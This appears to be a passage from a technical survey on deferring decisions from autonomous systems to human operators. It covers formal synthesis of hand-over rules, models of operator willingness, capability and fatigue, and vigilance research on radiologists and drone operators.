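A designer can also start from the requirement and have an algorithm derive the hand-over rule. Li, Sadigh and colleagues did this in *Synthesis for Human-in-the-Loop Control Systems* (2014) for a car that drives itself most of the time but occasionally needs its driver to take over. They wanted a controller that decides when to call the driver based on what it has observed so far, calls as seldom as possible, gives at least T time steps of warning, and drives correctly until those steps have passed.

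Their requirements contain no probabilities. In their main example, car A must keep car B in view without hitting anything, while car C may cut in between them. The algorithm first looks for a controller that succeeds whatever the other cars do. If there is none, it builds a graph of the moves by which the other cars can force a failure. It then chooses a set of moves to watch for, so that failure is impossible unless another car makes one of them. The car drives itself until one of these moves occurs, then calls the driver.

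To guarantee the warning time, the algorithm first excludes every state fewer than T steps from a failure. It then picks the set of moves with the lowest total penalty from those that remain. A move's penalty is higher if it would put the driver in control for longer, and lower if the traffic had many other moves available, which makes the dangerous one less likely. For the car-following example with T = 1, the algorithm found three moves to watch for. In two of them, car B stays where it is and car C advances one or two squares. In the third, car B advances one square and car C advances two.

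A longer warning means more unnecessary calls. Suppose the other cars have two equally likely moves at each step and cause a failure only if they make the bad move every time. A call made one step ahead is then necessary half the time, while a call made three steps ahead is necessary only one time in eight.

This model includes little detail about the driver. Li and colleagues allow the human to respond to the surroundings in any way, and leave more detailed driver models to later work. They assume that the driver takes over within T steps, and cite reaction times of 1 to 2.5 seconds. But some drivers take much longer than average to respond, and the guarantee does not cover those who miss the deadline. It also does not cover what drivers do after taking over.

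### Weighing success against the operator's effort

In *Pareto efficiency in synthesizing shared autonomy policies with temporal logic constraints*, Fu and Topcu (2014) build three MDPs: one for the system under automatic control, one for the same system under human control, and one for the operator's state of mind. Requests from the machine can change the operator's state, for example from inattentive to attentive, and the operator can take over only in certain states. The machine therefore has to request attention before it needs help.

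In the first example, a robot arm moves objects from a table into a box. It succeeds in 85% of attempts on small objects and 50% on large ones, while a person operating it remotely succeeds in 95% and 75%. Each step counts as 10 units of human effort if the operator ends it fully attentive and 5 otherwise. With one object of each kind on the table, the fastest policy is to request the operator's attention immediately and hand over whenever possible. The policy that requires the least human effort is to leave everything to the robot, which eventually gets both objects into the box.

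Between these extremes, the designer has to decide how much each aim matters. With a weight of 0.8 on speed and 0.2 on effort, the resulting policy has the robot ask the operator to stay attentive while the large object is on the table, and tell them to relax when only the small one is left. If the operator is attentive at that point, they make one attempt, and the robot is likely to take over if that attempt fails.

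This follows from the success rates. For a large object, a person needs 1.33 attempts on average and the robot needs 2, so handing over saves two-thirds of an attempt. For a small object, a person needs 1.05 and the robot needs 1.18, so handing over saves only about an eighth of an attempt.

Fu and Topcu look for policies that are Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does better on one aim without doing worse on the other. The simplest way to find such policies is to optimise a weighted sum of the two aims, but as the weights change, the answer tends to jump between a few extremes. Their method instead minimises the largest weighted shortfall from the best achievable result on each aim. This also finds compromises between those extremes, some of which require the machine to choose at random. In their second example, a robot crosses a five-by-five grid of pavement, grass, gravel and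 sand, and all the policies they found involved random choices.

The measure of success discounts later results. In the robot-arm example, each step's delay multiplies the value of success by 0.98, so success after 34 steps counts for about half as much as immediate success. A score of 0.5 could mean a certain but slow success or an even chance of an immediate one, so a designer cannot tell from that score whether the probability of success meets a requirement such as "at least 0.90".

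Fu and Topcu took the human models as given and did not measure them on people. They also point out that a tired or bored operator would make more mistakes, but in their model the operator's state of mind affects only whether they can take over, not how well they do.

### Putting human error into the model

Safety engineers have long estimated how often people make mistakes at work. Bolton, Zheng and Kang (2021), in *A formal method for including the probability of erroneous human task behavior*, put such estimates into PRISM. They start from a description of how a person should carry out a task, and a translator adds the ways each step can go wrong. For example, the person might skip the step, repeat it or do something else instead.

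The probabilities come from CREAM (Cognitive Reliability and Error Analysis Method), which considers nine working conditions, including time pressure, training and the quality of procedures. Let S be the number of conditions that improve performance minus the number that reduce it. The probability of an error is then

10^(C + aS² + bS + c),

with separate constants for errors of observation, interpretation, planning and execution. For interpretation the constants are C = −1.3495, a = 0.0041, b = −0.2046 and c = 0.2244. The probability of misinterpreting something is therefore 1.3% when S = 4, 7.5% when S = 0 and 57% when S = −4.

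Formulas like this could replace the single number h in the deferral rule. Suppose a reviewer has to observe, interpret, plan and execute once each, and the four errors are independent. Then h is about 0.98 in good conditions (S = 4) and about 0.88 in neutral ones (S = 0). The requirement of 0.90 in the single-deadline example is then met in good conditions when r is at least 0.65, but cannot be met in neutral conditions, because even an operator who always answers succeeds only about 88% of the time.

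Bolton and colleagues tried the method on two cash-machine designs, one that returns the card before the cash and one that returns it after. People tend to leave their card behind when the cash comes first, because they already have what they came for. In the model, the probability of this was 4.5%, close to the 5% or so that experiments have found for comparable slips. The probability of leaving either the card or the cash was 7.3% with the cash first and 6.4% with the card first. Bolton and colleagues think these figures look high for such a familiar task, and argue that ranking designs correctly matters more than getting the absolute numbers right. A correct ranking may be enough for choosing between two screens, but a deferral rule needs the absolute number because it compares the operator with the machine.

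Exact checking of the cash-machine model ran out of memory after more than 24 hours on a computer with 128 gigabytes. Statistical checking with 25,000 samples took 37 seconds and estimated the overall error probability at 0.073, with a 99% confidence interval from 0.069 to 0.078. But when the model allowed several next steps, the sampling chose among them with equal probability. In the waiting example, this would mean tossing a coin each minute to choose between waiting and taking the decision back. That policy succeeds 80% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best policy and 75% for the worst, so the 80% figure is not a guarantee.

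### When the model grows too large

The cash machine has one user and a few screens, but a hand-over system can have many components, and Mertens and colleagues note that the number of states grows exponentially with the number of components. If a remote agent is responsible for 43 cars, as at Waymo, and each car is either driving, waiting for an answer or stuck, the cars alone have 3^43 combined states, about 3 × 10^20. If the cars are interchangeable, the model only has to record how many are in each condition, which reduces the number of states to 990. This shortcut fails when the requests differ in urgency or the model has to track how long each car has waited.

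Another option is to check the parts separately. In assume-guarantee reasoning, the designer proves something about one component by assuming that its neighbours behave in a certain way, then proves that they do. In Mertens and colleagues' example, a message passes from a sender through a channel to a receiver. The sender's messages collide with probability below 0.1. If that bound holds, the channel broadcasts the message with probability at least 0.8, and if that second bound holds, the receiver gets the message with probability at least 0.7. The 0.7 bound therefore holds for the whole system, although nobody has built the combined model. Mertens and colleagues extend this kind of proof to parametric models, so that it can cover every parameter value in a range.

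An alert that travels from a car through a dispatch system to an operator has the same structure. The designer could check the car and the dispatch system against engineering data, but would still need a model of the operator.

### A proof about a model of the operator

Suppose the 0.5 chance of an answer in each minute was estimated from 100 minutes of records. Given sampling error alone, the true chance, a, could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.6. The policy of always waiting succeeds with probability 0.95a / (0.05 + 0.95a), which ranges from 0.88 to 0.92 for these values of a. The requirement of 0.90 holds only if a is at least 0.474, so we can't tell from these records whether the system meets it, however precisely the program calculates.

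A mistake in the structure of the model can do more damage. Suppose that 20% of operators are away and never answer, while the rest answer with probability 0.625 in each minute. Half of all requests still get an answer in the first minute, as the model predicts. But a machine that always waits fails in every case sent to an absent operator, and its overall success rate is 0.74, lower than the 0.80 it would have achieved by never asking. Widening the range for a to between 0.4 and 0.6 would not have revealed this, because in the model a silent operator is as likely to answer in the tenth minute as in the first.

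A designer who is unsure of the model's structure can check several versions. Shaikh and Krishnan (2013), in *A Framework for Analysing Driver Interactions with Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, studied whether vehicles in a convoy keep a safe stopping distance when their drivers are tired. Experiments had measured how reaction time depends on the way a driver gives commands, but no study showed how to combine this effect with fatigue. They therefore wrote several candidate formulas and checked them all with a model checker. It searches for any violation within a set number of steps, without using probabilities. If it finds none, safety within that number of steps does not depend on which candidate is right.

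Shaikh and Krishnan state that they do not validate the behaviour model, and suggest reading it as a record of the assumptions about the driver. Their checker could try only the formulas they had written, so if none of those describes real drivers, a result of "safe" is not evidence of safety on the road. To find out whether any of them does, researchers need to observe people at work, and they can also learn a model directly from those observations.

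## Opportunity, willingness and capability of the operator

A model checker needs probabilities for the operator. Cámara and colleagues derive them from where the operator is, whether they are busy, how stressed they are and how much training they have had. Their example is the wind and solar monitoring service, which has a quick automated routine and a slower but more effective technician.

### From facts about a person to a probability

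The model sorts these facts into three factors, adapted from a classification that Eskins and Sanders developed for computer security.

Opportunity is whether the technician can act now. It equals 1 if the technician is on site and not busy, and 0 otherwise. If it is 0, the system does not ask.

Willingness covers passing influences on a person's disposition to do the job, such as load, stamina and stress. The worked model uses only stress, on a scale from 0 to 10:

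willingness = (10 − stress) / 10.

Capability is how likely the technician is to do the job successfully, given lasting attributes such as training. With training on a scale from 0 to 1, capability equals

- training / 3, if training is below 0.4;
- training, if it is between 0.4 and 0.8;
- 1, if training is above 0.8.

If the technician has the opportunity, the probability of success is willingness multiplied by capability. In the basic deferral rule, opportunity and willingness together correspond roughly to r, the probability of an answer in time, and capability corresponds roughly to h, the probability that the answer is right.

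| Technician | Training | Stress | Capability | Willingness | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.7 | 3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.49 |
| C | 0.3 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 |

Technician C is completely relaxed and always willing, but fails nine times in ten.

Capability jumps at two training scores. A technician with a score of 0.39 has a capability of 0.13, and one with 0.40 has a capability of 0.40. Just above 0.8, capability rises from 0.8 to 1, so a relaxed technician with a score of 0.81 never fails. The error formula that Bolton and colleagues use gives a failure rate of about 2% even in good working conditions. Cámara and colleagues intend the function to penalise poor training and reward good training, but they present no data for the thresholds.

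The human model allows for several technicians with different levels of training. The system uses opportunity, willingness and capability to help decide whether to send a request, but it picks the recipient at random from the technicians who are on site and free. If technicians A, B and C are all free, a random pick succeeds 46% of the time, whereas A would succeed 80% of the time.

### The request and the fallback

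The system sends the technician a text message naming the processor to deploy. The technician has to work out which devices need a processor, decide which of them fit on the processors already running, restart the processors that receive new devices, and start the new processor. If some devices are still unattached when the 50-second wait ends, the automated routine takes over, and the system checks the result ten seconds later.

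In the formal model, the technician always takes the same amount of time, after which the job succeeds or fails at random. A refusal, an unread message and a failed attempt therefore all cause the same delay. A real technician who cannot help might say so within five seconds, but the published strategy has no step for a refusal. With such a step, the automated routine, which adds 80 requests per second, could start 45 seconds earlier and handle 3,600 more requests.

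The model also has no step for a technician who is nearly finished, because every attempt in it ends before the automated routine begins. After 50 seconds, a real technician may have restarted some processors but not yet reattached their devices, and the routine would start in the middle of that work.

### What the calculation found

Cámara and colleagues score each strategy by its total utility over 200 time steps. The utility at each step is 0.8 times the share of the maximum request rate that the system achieves, plus 0.2 times the share of processors that it leaves switched off. The model is a stochastic game in which the software and the technician form one player and the environment is the opposing player. The environment only advances time, so the results are averages over the technician's successes and failures.

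They ran the model checker separately for many combinations of training and stress, which they call states.

| Strategy | Average utility |
|---|---|
| Always use the automated routine | 112.75 |
| Always ask the technician first | 114.66 |
| Use whichever is better in each state | 118.17 |

Asking the operator first is better than going straight to the automated routine in 45.12% of states. It gains an average of 12.0 in those states and would lose an average of 6.4 in the others, as calculated from the averages in the table. The losses are small because a failed request only delays the automated routine, which then runs as the fallback.

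Cámara and colleagues report that choosing by state improves on the automated routine by 7.94% and on the human strategy by 7.81%. These figures overstate the benefit because they are based on the difference between the better and the worse option in each state, which averages 8.93. A system that always uses the routine already gets the better option in 55% of states. Comparing the averages directly gives an improvement of 5.42, or 4.8%, over the routine, and 3.1% over always asking first.

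The results also indicate that the lowest success probability at which the system should ask is between 0.13 and 0.2. A fully trained technician is worth asking at stress level 8, where the probability of success is 0.2, but a technician with training just below 0.4 is not worth asking even at zero stress, where the probability is 0.13. If the states are spread evenly over both scales, the share with a success probability above p is about 0.6 − 0.89p for values of p in this range. Setting that share equal to 0.4512 puts the break-even point at about 0.17, so the system should ask A or B but not C. The threshold is low because a failure wastes only the waiting time, while a success brings a higher request rate for the rest of the run.

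At this threshold, the jump at 0.4 matters much more than the one at 0.8. The system should never ask a technician with a training score of 0.39 but should ask one with 0.40 at any stress level up to about 5.7, even though few training assessments are accurate to 0.01.

The 45.12% is a share of the combinations on a grid, not of working time. If all the technicians had training above 0.8 and their stress were spread evenly, the system should ask in about 83% of cases. The calculation also applies only to a technician who is on site and free. If technicians were available only 60% of the time, whatever their stress level, the improvement over the automated routine would fall from 4.8% to 2.9%.

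The utility score includes the cost of running processors but not the technician's time. If interrupting a technician lowered utility by 12 units, the average gain from asking in the states where asking is the better choice would disappear.

No technician took part in the study, and Cámara and colleagues leave live experiments with people to future work. *Analyzing Self-Adaptation Via Model Checking of Stochastic Games* (Cámara, Garlan and colleagues, 2017), a later chapter that reuses the example, presents this kind of analysis as a way to gain a "preliminary understanding" of a design with less effort than simulations or prototypes. It is reasonable to read the figures above this way, since they show how a system should choose if technicians behave as the formulas assume.

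### Whether the factors can be multiplied

Multiplying willingness by capability gives the probability of success if willingness is the probability that the technician attempts the job and capability is the probability that an attempt succeeds under the same conditions. In the model, however, capability depends only on training. If stress also makes people clumsier, the product overestimates their chance of success. For example, if a stress level of 3 reduced Technician B's capability from 0.7 to 0.6, B would succeed 42% of the time instead of 49%.

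The product can also be wrong because people choose which jobs to take on. Suppose half of all jobs are easy and half are hard, and a technician succeeds at 95% of the easy jobs and 45% of the hard ones they attempt. If they accept 90% of the easy jobs and 30% of the hard ones, their average willingness is 0.6 and their average capability is 0.7, which gives a product of 0.42. The true success rate is 0.5 × (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.45), or about 0.50. A technician who instead accepts 30% of the easy jobs and 90% of the hard ones has the same two averages, but completes only about 35% of all jobs successfully.

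With a break-even point of 0.17, none of these errors would change the decision. But in the rough calculation for extra load that lasts only two minutes, the break-even point was about 0.48. In that case, the system should ask the technician who prefers easy jobs, even though the product of 0.42 would rule out asking.

The product also does not show which factor is low. A reluctant expert with willingness 0.2 and capability 1 gets the same score as an eager novice with willingness 1 and capability 0.2. This does no harm in the sensor network, because the system detects either kind of failure and starts the routine. Under the basic deferral rule, however, a wrong answer is final, and the fallback helps only when the operator does not answer. With a fallback that succeeds 75% of the time, handing over to the reluctant expert succeeds with probability 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.80, compared with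 0.20 for the eager novice. A system that cannot detect and undo mistakes therefore needs separate values for willingness and capability.

### Availability and stress as single measures

A yes-or-no measure of opportunity treats a technician who will be free in 20 seconds the same as one who has gone home. Suppose the system waits those 20 seconds and then gives technician A the usual 50. Over these 70 seconds it forgoes 80 requests per second, or 5,600 in total. If the extra load then lasts ten minutes, A's 80% chance of gaining 70 requests per second is worth 0.8 × 70 × 600 = 33,600 requests. The system should wait and ask, but a yes-or-no measure rules this out. Electric Elves handled such cases better because its planner could postpone a decision and allow for changes in the user's location.

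Stress is an even narrower measure of willingness. Under the formula, a relaxed technician always agrees, however tedious the job, and a technician at stress level 6 ignores an emergency as often as a routine message. Cámara and colleagues mention load and stamina as further influences, and the general form of their model can include them. Later work adds more stable differences between people. *A Probabilistic Model for Personality Trait Focused Explainability* uses personality traits to decide how much explanation a system should give someone, and demonstrates this with a purpose-built computer game.

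A designer could test whether willingness changes linearly with stress by recording technicians' stress levels and which requests they accept. This would take a lot of data, because even with 100 requests at each of the 11 whole-number stress levels from 0 to 10, the margin of error on each acceptance rate would be up to 10 percentage points either way. Extra factors would increase the number of combinations to test.

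The technician's stress level also stays fixed throughout the calculation. A request keeps them busy while they work on it, but does not make them more stressed or less willing to accept the next one.

### When refusal is a choice

In this model, a technician's refusal occurs by chance. Cámara and colleagues acknowledge that people may have aims of their own, and they plan to represent the human as a separate player in later versions.

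The fallback would then make the technician less willing to do the job. Suppose the technician thinks the job is worth the effort only if it adds more than 100 requests per second. Without a fallback, the job adds 150, so it is worth doing. With the fallback, the automated routine will soon add 80 anyway, and the technician's work adds only 70 more. A technician who knows this will leave the job to the routine, even though they care about the service and are no more stressed than before. A designer who measures willingness before adding a fallback would therefore overestimate how often people will help.

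Selecting people by stress could also change the stress they report. If the system relies on self-reports, even a fully trained technician can avoid all requests by reporting a stress level of 9, which lowers the calculated probability of success to 0.1. This matters when technicians have a reason to avoid the work, which is also when refusal is likely to be a problem.

### Explaining the request

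The system can sometimes improve the operator's chances of responding well before it hands over a task. *Reasoning about When to Provide Explanation for Human-in-the-loop Self-Adaptive Systems* (Li, Cámara and colleagues, 2020) studies when the system should explain its behaviour to the operator. An explanation can help the operator act effectively, but it delays the action. *Model-Based Explanation For Human-in-the-Loop Security* (Garlan and Schmerl, 2020), a project report on this work, adds the risk that the human makes a bad judgement.

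The method treats explanation as an optional step in a strategy. A probabilistic planner compares the expected utility with and without an explanation, given the operator's capability and the utility lost by generating one. The example is a news website that may be facing a denial-of-service attack, in which attackers flood a site with requests so that readers cannot reach it.

In the terms of the earlier model, let w be the operator's willingness, G the gain from a successful action, and k the cost of the explanation. If explaining raises capability from c₀ to c₁ and leaves willingness unchanged, the system should explain when

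w × (c₁ − c₀) × G > k.

Suppose that G is 10 and k is 1. For an operator with a willingness of 0.8 whose capability would rise from 0.5 to 0.7, the benefit of the explanation is 0.8 × 0.2 × 10 = 1.6. This exceeds k, so the system should give the explanation. For an equally willing expert whose capability would rise only from 0.90 to 0.95, the benefit is 0.4, so the system should skip it. The system should also skip it for an operator with a willingness of 0.3 whose capability would rise by 0.2, because the benefit is only 0.6.

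That last result changes if the explanation also persuades the operator to help. If willingness rises from 0.3 to 0.5 and capability from 0.5 to 0.7, the probability of success rises from 0.15 to 0.35. The explanation is then worth 2.0, twice its cost.

A system that can predict a task can also prepare the operator for it. *Hey! Preparing Humans to do Tasks in Self-adaptive Systems* (Li, Cámara et al., 2021) models notifications that help people understand the context of a task before they do it. A planner determines when to send a notification and in what form, and the paper illustrates this with people and robots delivering goods together. In the sensor network, an early message might also give a technician time to finish another job, so the system could influence whether the technician has the opportunity to respond when the request arrives.

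*Model-Based Explanation for Automated Decision Making* (Garlan, 2021) describes a related experiment with human participants. They received a set of priorities for a robot's route, covering travel time, safety and intrusiveness, and judged whether the robot's plan was the best one for those priorities. The plan was the best option in 24 scenarios but not in another 24. Fifty participants saw only the plan and its expected results. Another 49 also saw an alternative that the robot had rejected, such as a shorter journey with more expected collisions, and the reason for rejecting it.

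Participants with explanations were 3.8 times as likely to judge correctly (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 7.1). This is probably a ratio of odds rather than probabilities, because it comes from a logistic regression. If so, someone who would be right half the time without an explanation would be right about 79% of the time with one. With explanations, participants' confidence also rose by 0.42 points on a five-point scale. Participants without explanations tended to agree with the robot, so they made mistakes when its plan did not fit their priorities.

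The experiment supports the assumption that an explanation can raise capability, at least when the task is to judge a plan. It does not test the formula for stress and willingness, and the reported results do not include how long people took to read the explanations. A designer would need to know that delay to decide when to leave the explanation out.

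## Fatigue and workload as a changing state of the operator

Work tires people, so each request can make the operator less reliable on later ones. The system then has to plan a sequence of hand-overs instead of judging each one separately. The wind and solar example leaves out this effect, since its technician is as calm after ten requests as before the first.

### Saving the operator for the hard task

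Suppose a system faces an easy task followed by a hard one. The system succeeds at the easy task with probability 0.9 and at the hard task with probability 0.5. The operator always answers, and succeeds at either task with probability 0.95 when fresh but only 0.6 after doing one task.

| Easy task | Hard task | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Operator | 0.95 + 0.60 = 1.55 |
| Operator | Machine | 0.95 + 0.50 = 1.45 |
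| Machine | Operator | 0.90 + 0.95 = 1.85 |
| Machine | Machine | 0.90 + 0.50 = 1.40 |

The operator is better than the machine at both tasks, even when tired, so a system that always assigns a task to whichever is better at it will hand over both, for an expected 1.55 successes. If the system attempted the easy task itself and saved the operator for the hard one, the expected number would be 1.85. Handing over the easy task raises the chance of success on it by 0.05, but it also tires the operator, which lowers the chance of success on the hard task by 0.35.

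The loss depends on what comes later. If the hard task arrives only with probability q, the expected loss is 0.35q, and the system should hand over the easy task when q is below 1/7. If the machine succeeded at the hard task 80% of the time, it could do that task once the operator was tired, and the loss would fall to 0.95 − 0.80 = 0.15. If a break between the tasks restored the operator completely, handing over both would give a total of 1.90, so the break would be worthwhile if the delay reduced that total by less than 0.05.

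An MDP can make these comparisons if its state records how tired the operator is. The simplest record is a count of the tasks the operator has finished.

### A drone operator who tires

*Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems Interacting With Human Operators* (Feng, Wiltsche and colleagues, 2015) puts such a counter into a model of drone surveillance. The drone flies itself around a network of roads with six waypoints, while an operator steers the camera and judges the pictures. If a picture is poor, the drone circles and takes another. At three of the waypoints, the operator also chooses which road the drone takes next. Parts of the network lie in restricted zones, where flying is dangerous or an adversary is more likely to detect the drone.

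The model represents workload in two ways. The running total is a counter, k, of the pictures that the operator has handled since the mission began. The workload at the moment is either low or high, with equal probability for each picture. The operator's chance of getting a good picture is

- p, while k is below a fatigue threshold T;
- f × p, once k has reached T.

Here f is a discount for fatigue, and p is lower when momentary workload is high. Many of the calculations use p = 0.9 under low workload and p = 0.8 under high workload, with T = 10 and f = 0.7. On average, a fresh operator then gets a good picture 85% of the time and a tired one 59.5%.

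Feng and colleagues combined this operator model with a model of the drone and used PRISM to find the best flight plan. The operator picks roads with fixed probabilities in their MDP version but can pick any road in their game version, where the plan has to work against the worst possible choices. The game also has a delegation probability, the chance that the operator leaves the choice of road to the drone.

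Because the drone cannot do the camera work, the planner cannot assign it some pictures to keep the operator fresh for a difficult one. The planner can reduce the operator's workload only by choosing a route with fewer stops.

### How each parameter changed the mission

The expected time to cover all six waypoints was shorter with a higher fatigue threshold or a milder discount, and shortest when fatigue had no effect (f = 1). The mission also finished sooner when operators were more accurate and when high workload reduced their accuracy less.

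By a rough calculation, fatigue adds little time at the usual settings. A fresh operator needs an average of 1/0.85, or 1.18, pictures per waypoint, and a tired one needs 1.68. Each extra picture takes 10 time units, so fatigue adds about 5 units per waypoint, while flying from one point on the map to the next takes 60. With a threshold of 10 pictures, the operator may also finish before fatigue sets in, because covering six waypoints once takes only about seven. If the discount is severe (f = 0.2), however, a tired operator needs nearly six pictures per waypoint, and the drone spends about 49 units circling at each.

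Fatigue does little harm in this model partly because the operator always notices a poor picture and can try again. When nobody notices a tired operator's mistake, it can do much more harm than a short delay would.

For a shorter mission with three waypoints, Feng and colleagues calculated how much longer the drone takes when it avoids restricted zones. With the usual accuracy and fatigue settings, the fastest plan takes about 400 time units and enters a zone 0.75 times on average, while a plan that never enters one takes at least 1,040. Lower accuracy lengthened the mission for any given number of zone entries, and changing the fatigue settings had a smaller effect. The operator's road preferences had the largest effect, because an operator who tends to pick roads through a zone causes more entries, and the drone needs more time to compensate.

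These habits also changed the best flight plan. If the operator always avoids the zones, the plan that uses the least fuel (8 units) visits the sixth waypoint first, returns to the start and then goes to the second. If the operator takes roads through the zones, the best plan uses 5 units, and the drone goes to the second waypoint first and cuts through a zone to the sixth. Fatigue could not have changed either plan, because the calculation ignores the fuel the drone uses while circling.

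In the game version, missions were faster and avoiding the zones took less time when the operator delegated more often. Feng and colleagues give an expected time of around 3,500 units for missions with no delegation. The road map in the published model file suggests that the true worst case is unlimited, since an operator with full control could send the drone back and forth between two waypoints for ever. The figure may therefore reflect where the calculation stopped.

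The delegation probability does not depend on fatigue, but Feng and colleagues suggest making it higher for tired or busy operators. In this game, fatigue could then shorten a mission, because a tired operator would interfere less with the route.

Feng and colleagues had no data from real operators. They describe their numbers as fictional, chosen to follow general trends in research on human performance. The results show what these assumptions imply and that PRISM can calculate it. *Synthesis of Human-in-the-Loop Control Protocols for Autonomous Systems* (Feng, Wiltsche and colleagues, 2016), a journal version, presents the same approach with a detailed drone case study.

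### What the model files contain

PRISM's *Human-in-the-Loop UAV Mission Planning* provides both versions as files that anyone can run. In both, the counter never falls. An operator who has spent an hour watching the drone fly between waypoints is therefore modelled as being as tired as one who has just finished the last picture, so planning a pause brings no benefit. Fatigue also begins one picture later in the files than in the paper.

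In the game file on the PRISM site, a tired operator who handles a picture under high workload never fails. The file lists two outcomes for this case, with probabilities f × p and 1 − f × p, but both count as a good picture. In the MDP file, the second outcome is a bad picture, so the line in the game file is probably a typing error.

With f = 0.7, the error would raise a tired operator's average success rate from 59.5% to 81.5%. With f above about 0.78, a tired operator would do better than a fresh one. This is based on a reading of the file, and Feng and colleagues may have used a different version for their published results, so the error's effect on those results is unknown. The published trend, in which a milder discount shortens the mission, does not show which version they used, because the discount still applies under low workload and both versions would produce that trend.

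### The vigilance decrement

People's performance declines during a long watch, an effect psychologists call the vigilance decrement. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) traces the research to the Second World War, when radar operators began to miss more submarines and aircraft after 30 to 45 minutes. Norman Mackworth then asked Royal Air Force observers to watch a clock hand for two hours and report whenever it jumped two positions instead of one. Their performance dropped after half an hour.

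Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, call the decline in vigilance one of the most robust findings in cognitive psychology, but its cause remains unsettled. Feng and colleagues cite a study in which response rates began to fall after as little as three minutes and levelled off at 70–80% of their starting value. This resembles the discount of 0.7 in Feng and colleagues' model, although the model applies the whole drop at once. Fatigue may also reduce r, the probability that the operator answers, but the drone operator in their model always answers.

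People may detect fewer targets because they become less able to tell targets from non-targets or because they become more reluctant to raise an alarm. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) describes how researchers began to separate these causes in the early 1960s with signal detection theory, which uses both the share of targets that people detect and their rate of false alarms. In the illustration below, one case in ten is a target.

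| Operator | Targets detected | False alarms among non-targets | Correct answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 84% | 16% | 84% |
| Later, more reluctant to raise an alarm | 69% | 7% | 91% |
| Later, less able to tell the difference | 69% | 31% | 69% |

In both later rows the operator misses nearly twice as many targets as at the start, but the reluctant operator's overall accuracy has risen. A deferral rule with a single success rate, h, would therefore rate that operator as better than at the start, even if each missed target is a disaster.

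Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, warn that many common vigilance tasks cannot reliably separate the two causes, for example because they produce too few false alarms. The review *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* reports an argument that reluctance explains much of the decline.

### Readings of mammograms

A result from workshops for radiologists in Australia and New Zealand appears to show rapid fatigue. Specificity, the share of cancer-free cases that readers correctly identify as normal, was 82.74% in the early morning and 71.70% in the late morning. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites this result as an example of how human performance changes over time.

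The original study, *Effect of time of day on radiology image interpretations* (Alshabibi, Suleiman and colleagues, 2020), does not show that the radiologists became tired. It analysed 197 reading assessments, apparently one for each of the 197 radiologists, so the early and late figures would come from different people. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *Reading Mammograms?* (2020), the researchers ruled out fatigue as an explanation because the sessions did not resemble a normal working day.

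Each radiologist read 60 cases, of which 40 were normal, so the difference is about four extra false alarms per reader. Specificity returned to 81.39% in the mid-afternoon, then fell to 73.95% in the late afternoon. The share of cancers detected did not change significantly, though it was slightly higher in the late morning. This looks more like a greater willingness to raise an alarm than a loss of skill. Another study, *Time of day does not affect radiologists' accuracy in Breast lesion Detection*, found no significant difference in either measure.

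Records from routine screening are better evidence because they follow experts through their normal work. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues analysed mammograms from more than a million women in England, read by 360 experts. The experts detected cancers at the same rate throughout runs of up to 200 cases, which take about two hours at the median reading time. The share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.66% at the start of a run to 3.24% at the 200th case, mostly because of fewer false alarms, and the average reading time fell from 74 to 55 seconds. In part of the data, pairs of experts read the same cases in opposite orders, and recalls fell in both orders, so an uneven mix of patients is unlikely to explain the fall.

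Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021) found a slow decline in detection across 2.9 million readings by 148 radiologists in Norway (*Does it matter for the radiologists' performance*).

| Position in the batch | Cancers detected | Normal cases correctly identified |
|---|---|---|
| 10th | 88.6% | 94.8% |
| 60th | 87.7% | 95.2% |
| 150th | 85.9% | 95.9% |
| 300th | 82.4% | 96.8% |

These detection rates leave out cancers that both readers missed. They also come from a regression that assumes a smooth trend, so they could not have shown a sudden drop. The unadjusted rates also fall gradually, from 88.8% at positions 4–16 to 83.7% beyond position 66.

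Overall accuracy in the Norwegian data rises from 94.8% at the 10th position to 96.7% at the 300th because most cases are normal. Taken at face value, the estimates imply 21 fewer false alarms and 0.14 more missed cancers per thousand readings. The later readings are worse only if a missed cancer matters more than about 150 false alarms, which is plausible when many of those alarms end in a second look by colleagues.

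Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that readers in both countries may have become more reluctant to raise an alarm, and that this led the Norwegian readers to miss more cancers because they started from a different balance between misses and false alarms.

The English experts set their own pace and chose when to take breaks, which may be why their detection rate held up. A remote agent who answers questions from waiting cars has much less control over pace and breaks. The drone operator's job also differs from a standard vigilance test. In *Vigilance and Automation*, a simulation study with 131 participants, Wohleber (2019) points out that people who supervise several drones have to switch between tasks and have automation to help them. A designer cannot safely apply a fatigue curve from radar screens or mammograms to these jobs.

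Accuracy is lower on very long shifts. *Fatigue in radiology*, a review, describes a study of ten trainee radiologists who worked shifts of more than ten hours. Major discrepancies between their first reports and the final ones occurred in 2% of cases in the last two hours, compared with 1% earlier. A study of 2.9 million examinations also found more major discrepancies on longer and busier shifts, and towards the end of shifts.

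### Breaks, overload and too little work

In the English data, experts began with a recall rate of about 5% after at least eight hours away from reading, and 4.7% after a break of 20 minutes or more. The shorter break had therefore undone most of the earlier fall in recall rate. Since their detection of cancer had not declined, the break mainly brought back false alarms. In laboratory tasks, breaks usually reduce the vigilance decrement, though Taylor-Phillips and colleagues note that not every study finds this.

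Current workload also affects how quickly people tire. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe a study of 22 airport baggage screeners whose performance declined over time when bags arrived at a high rate, but declined little when the rate was low or medium. The drone model does not reproduce this, since with the usual settings fatigue reduces accuracy by 27 percentage points under low workload and by 24 under high workload.

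Wang and Pinto cite empirical evidence that low workload can also degrade performance, and they list boredom among the hidden states that a model of an operator may need. The drone model excludes such an effect of low workload, because it assumes that accuracy under low workload is always at least as good as under high workload.

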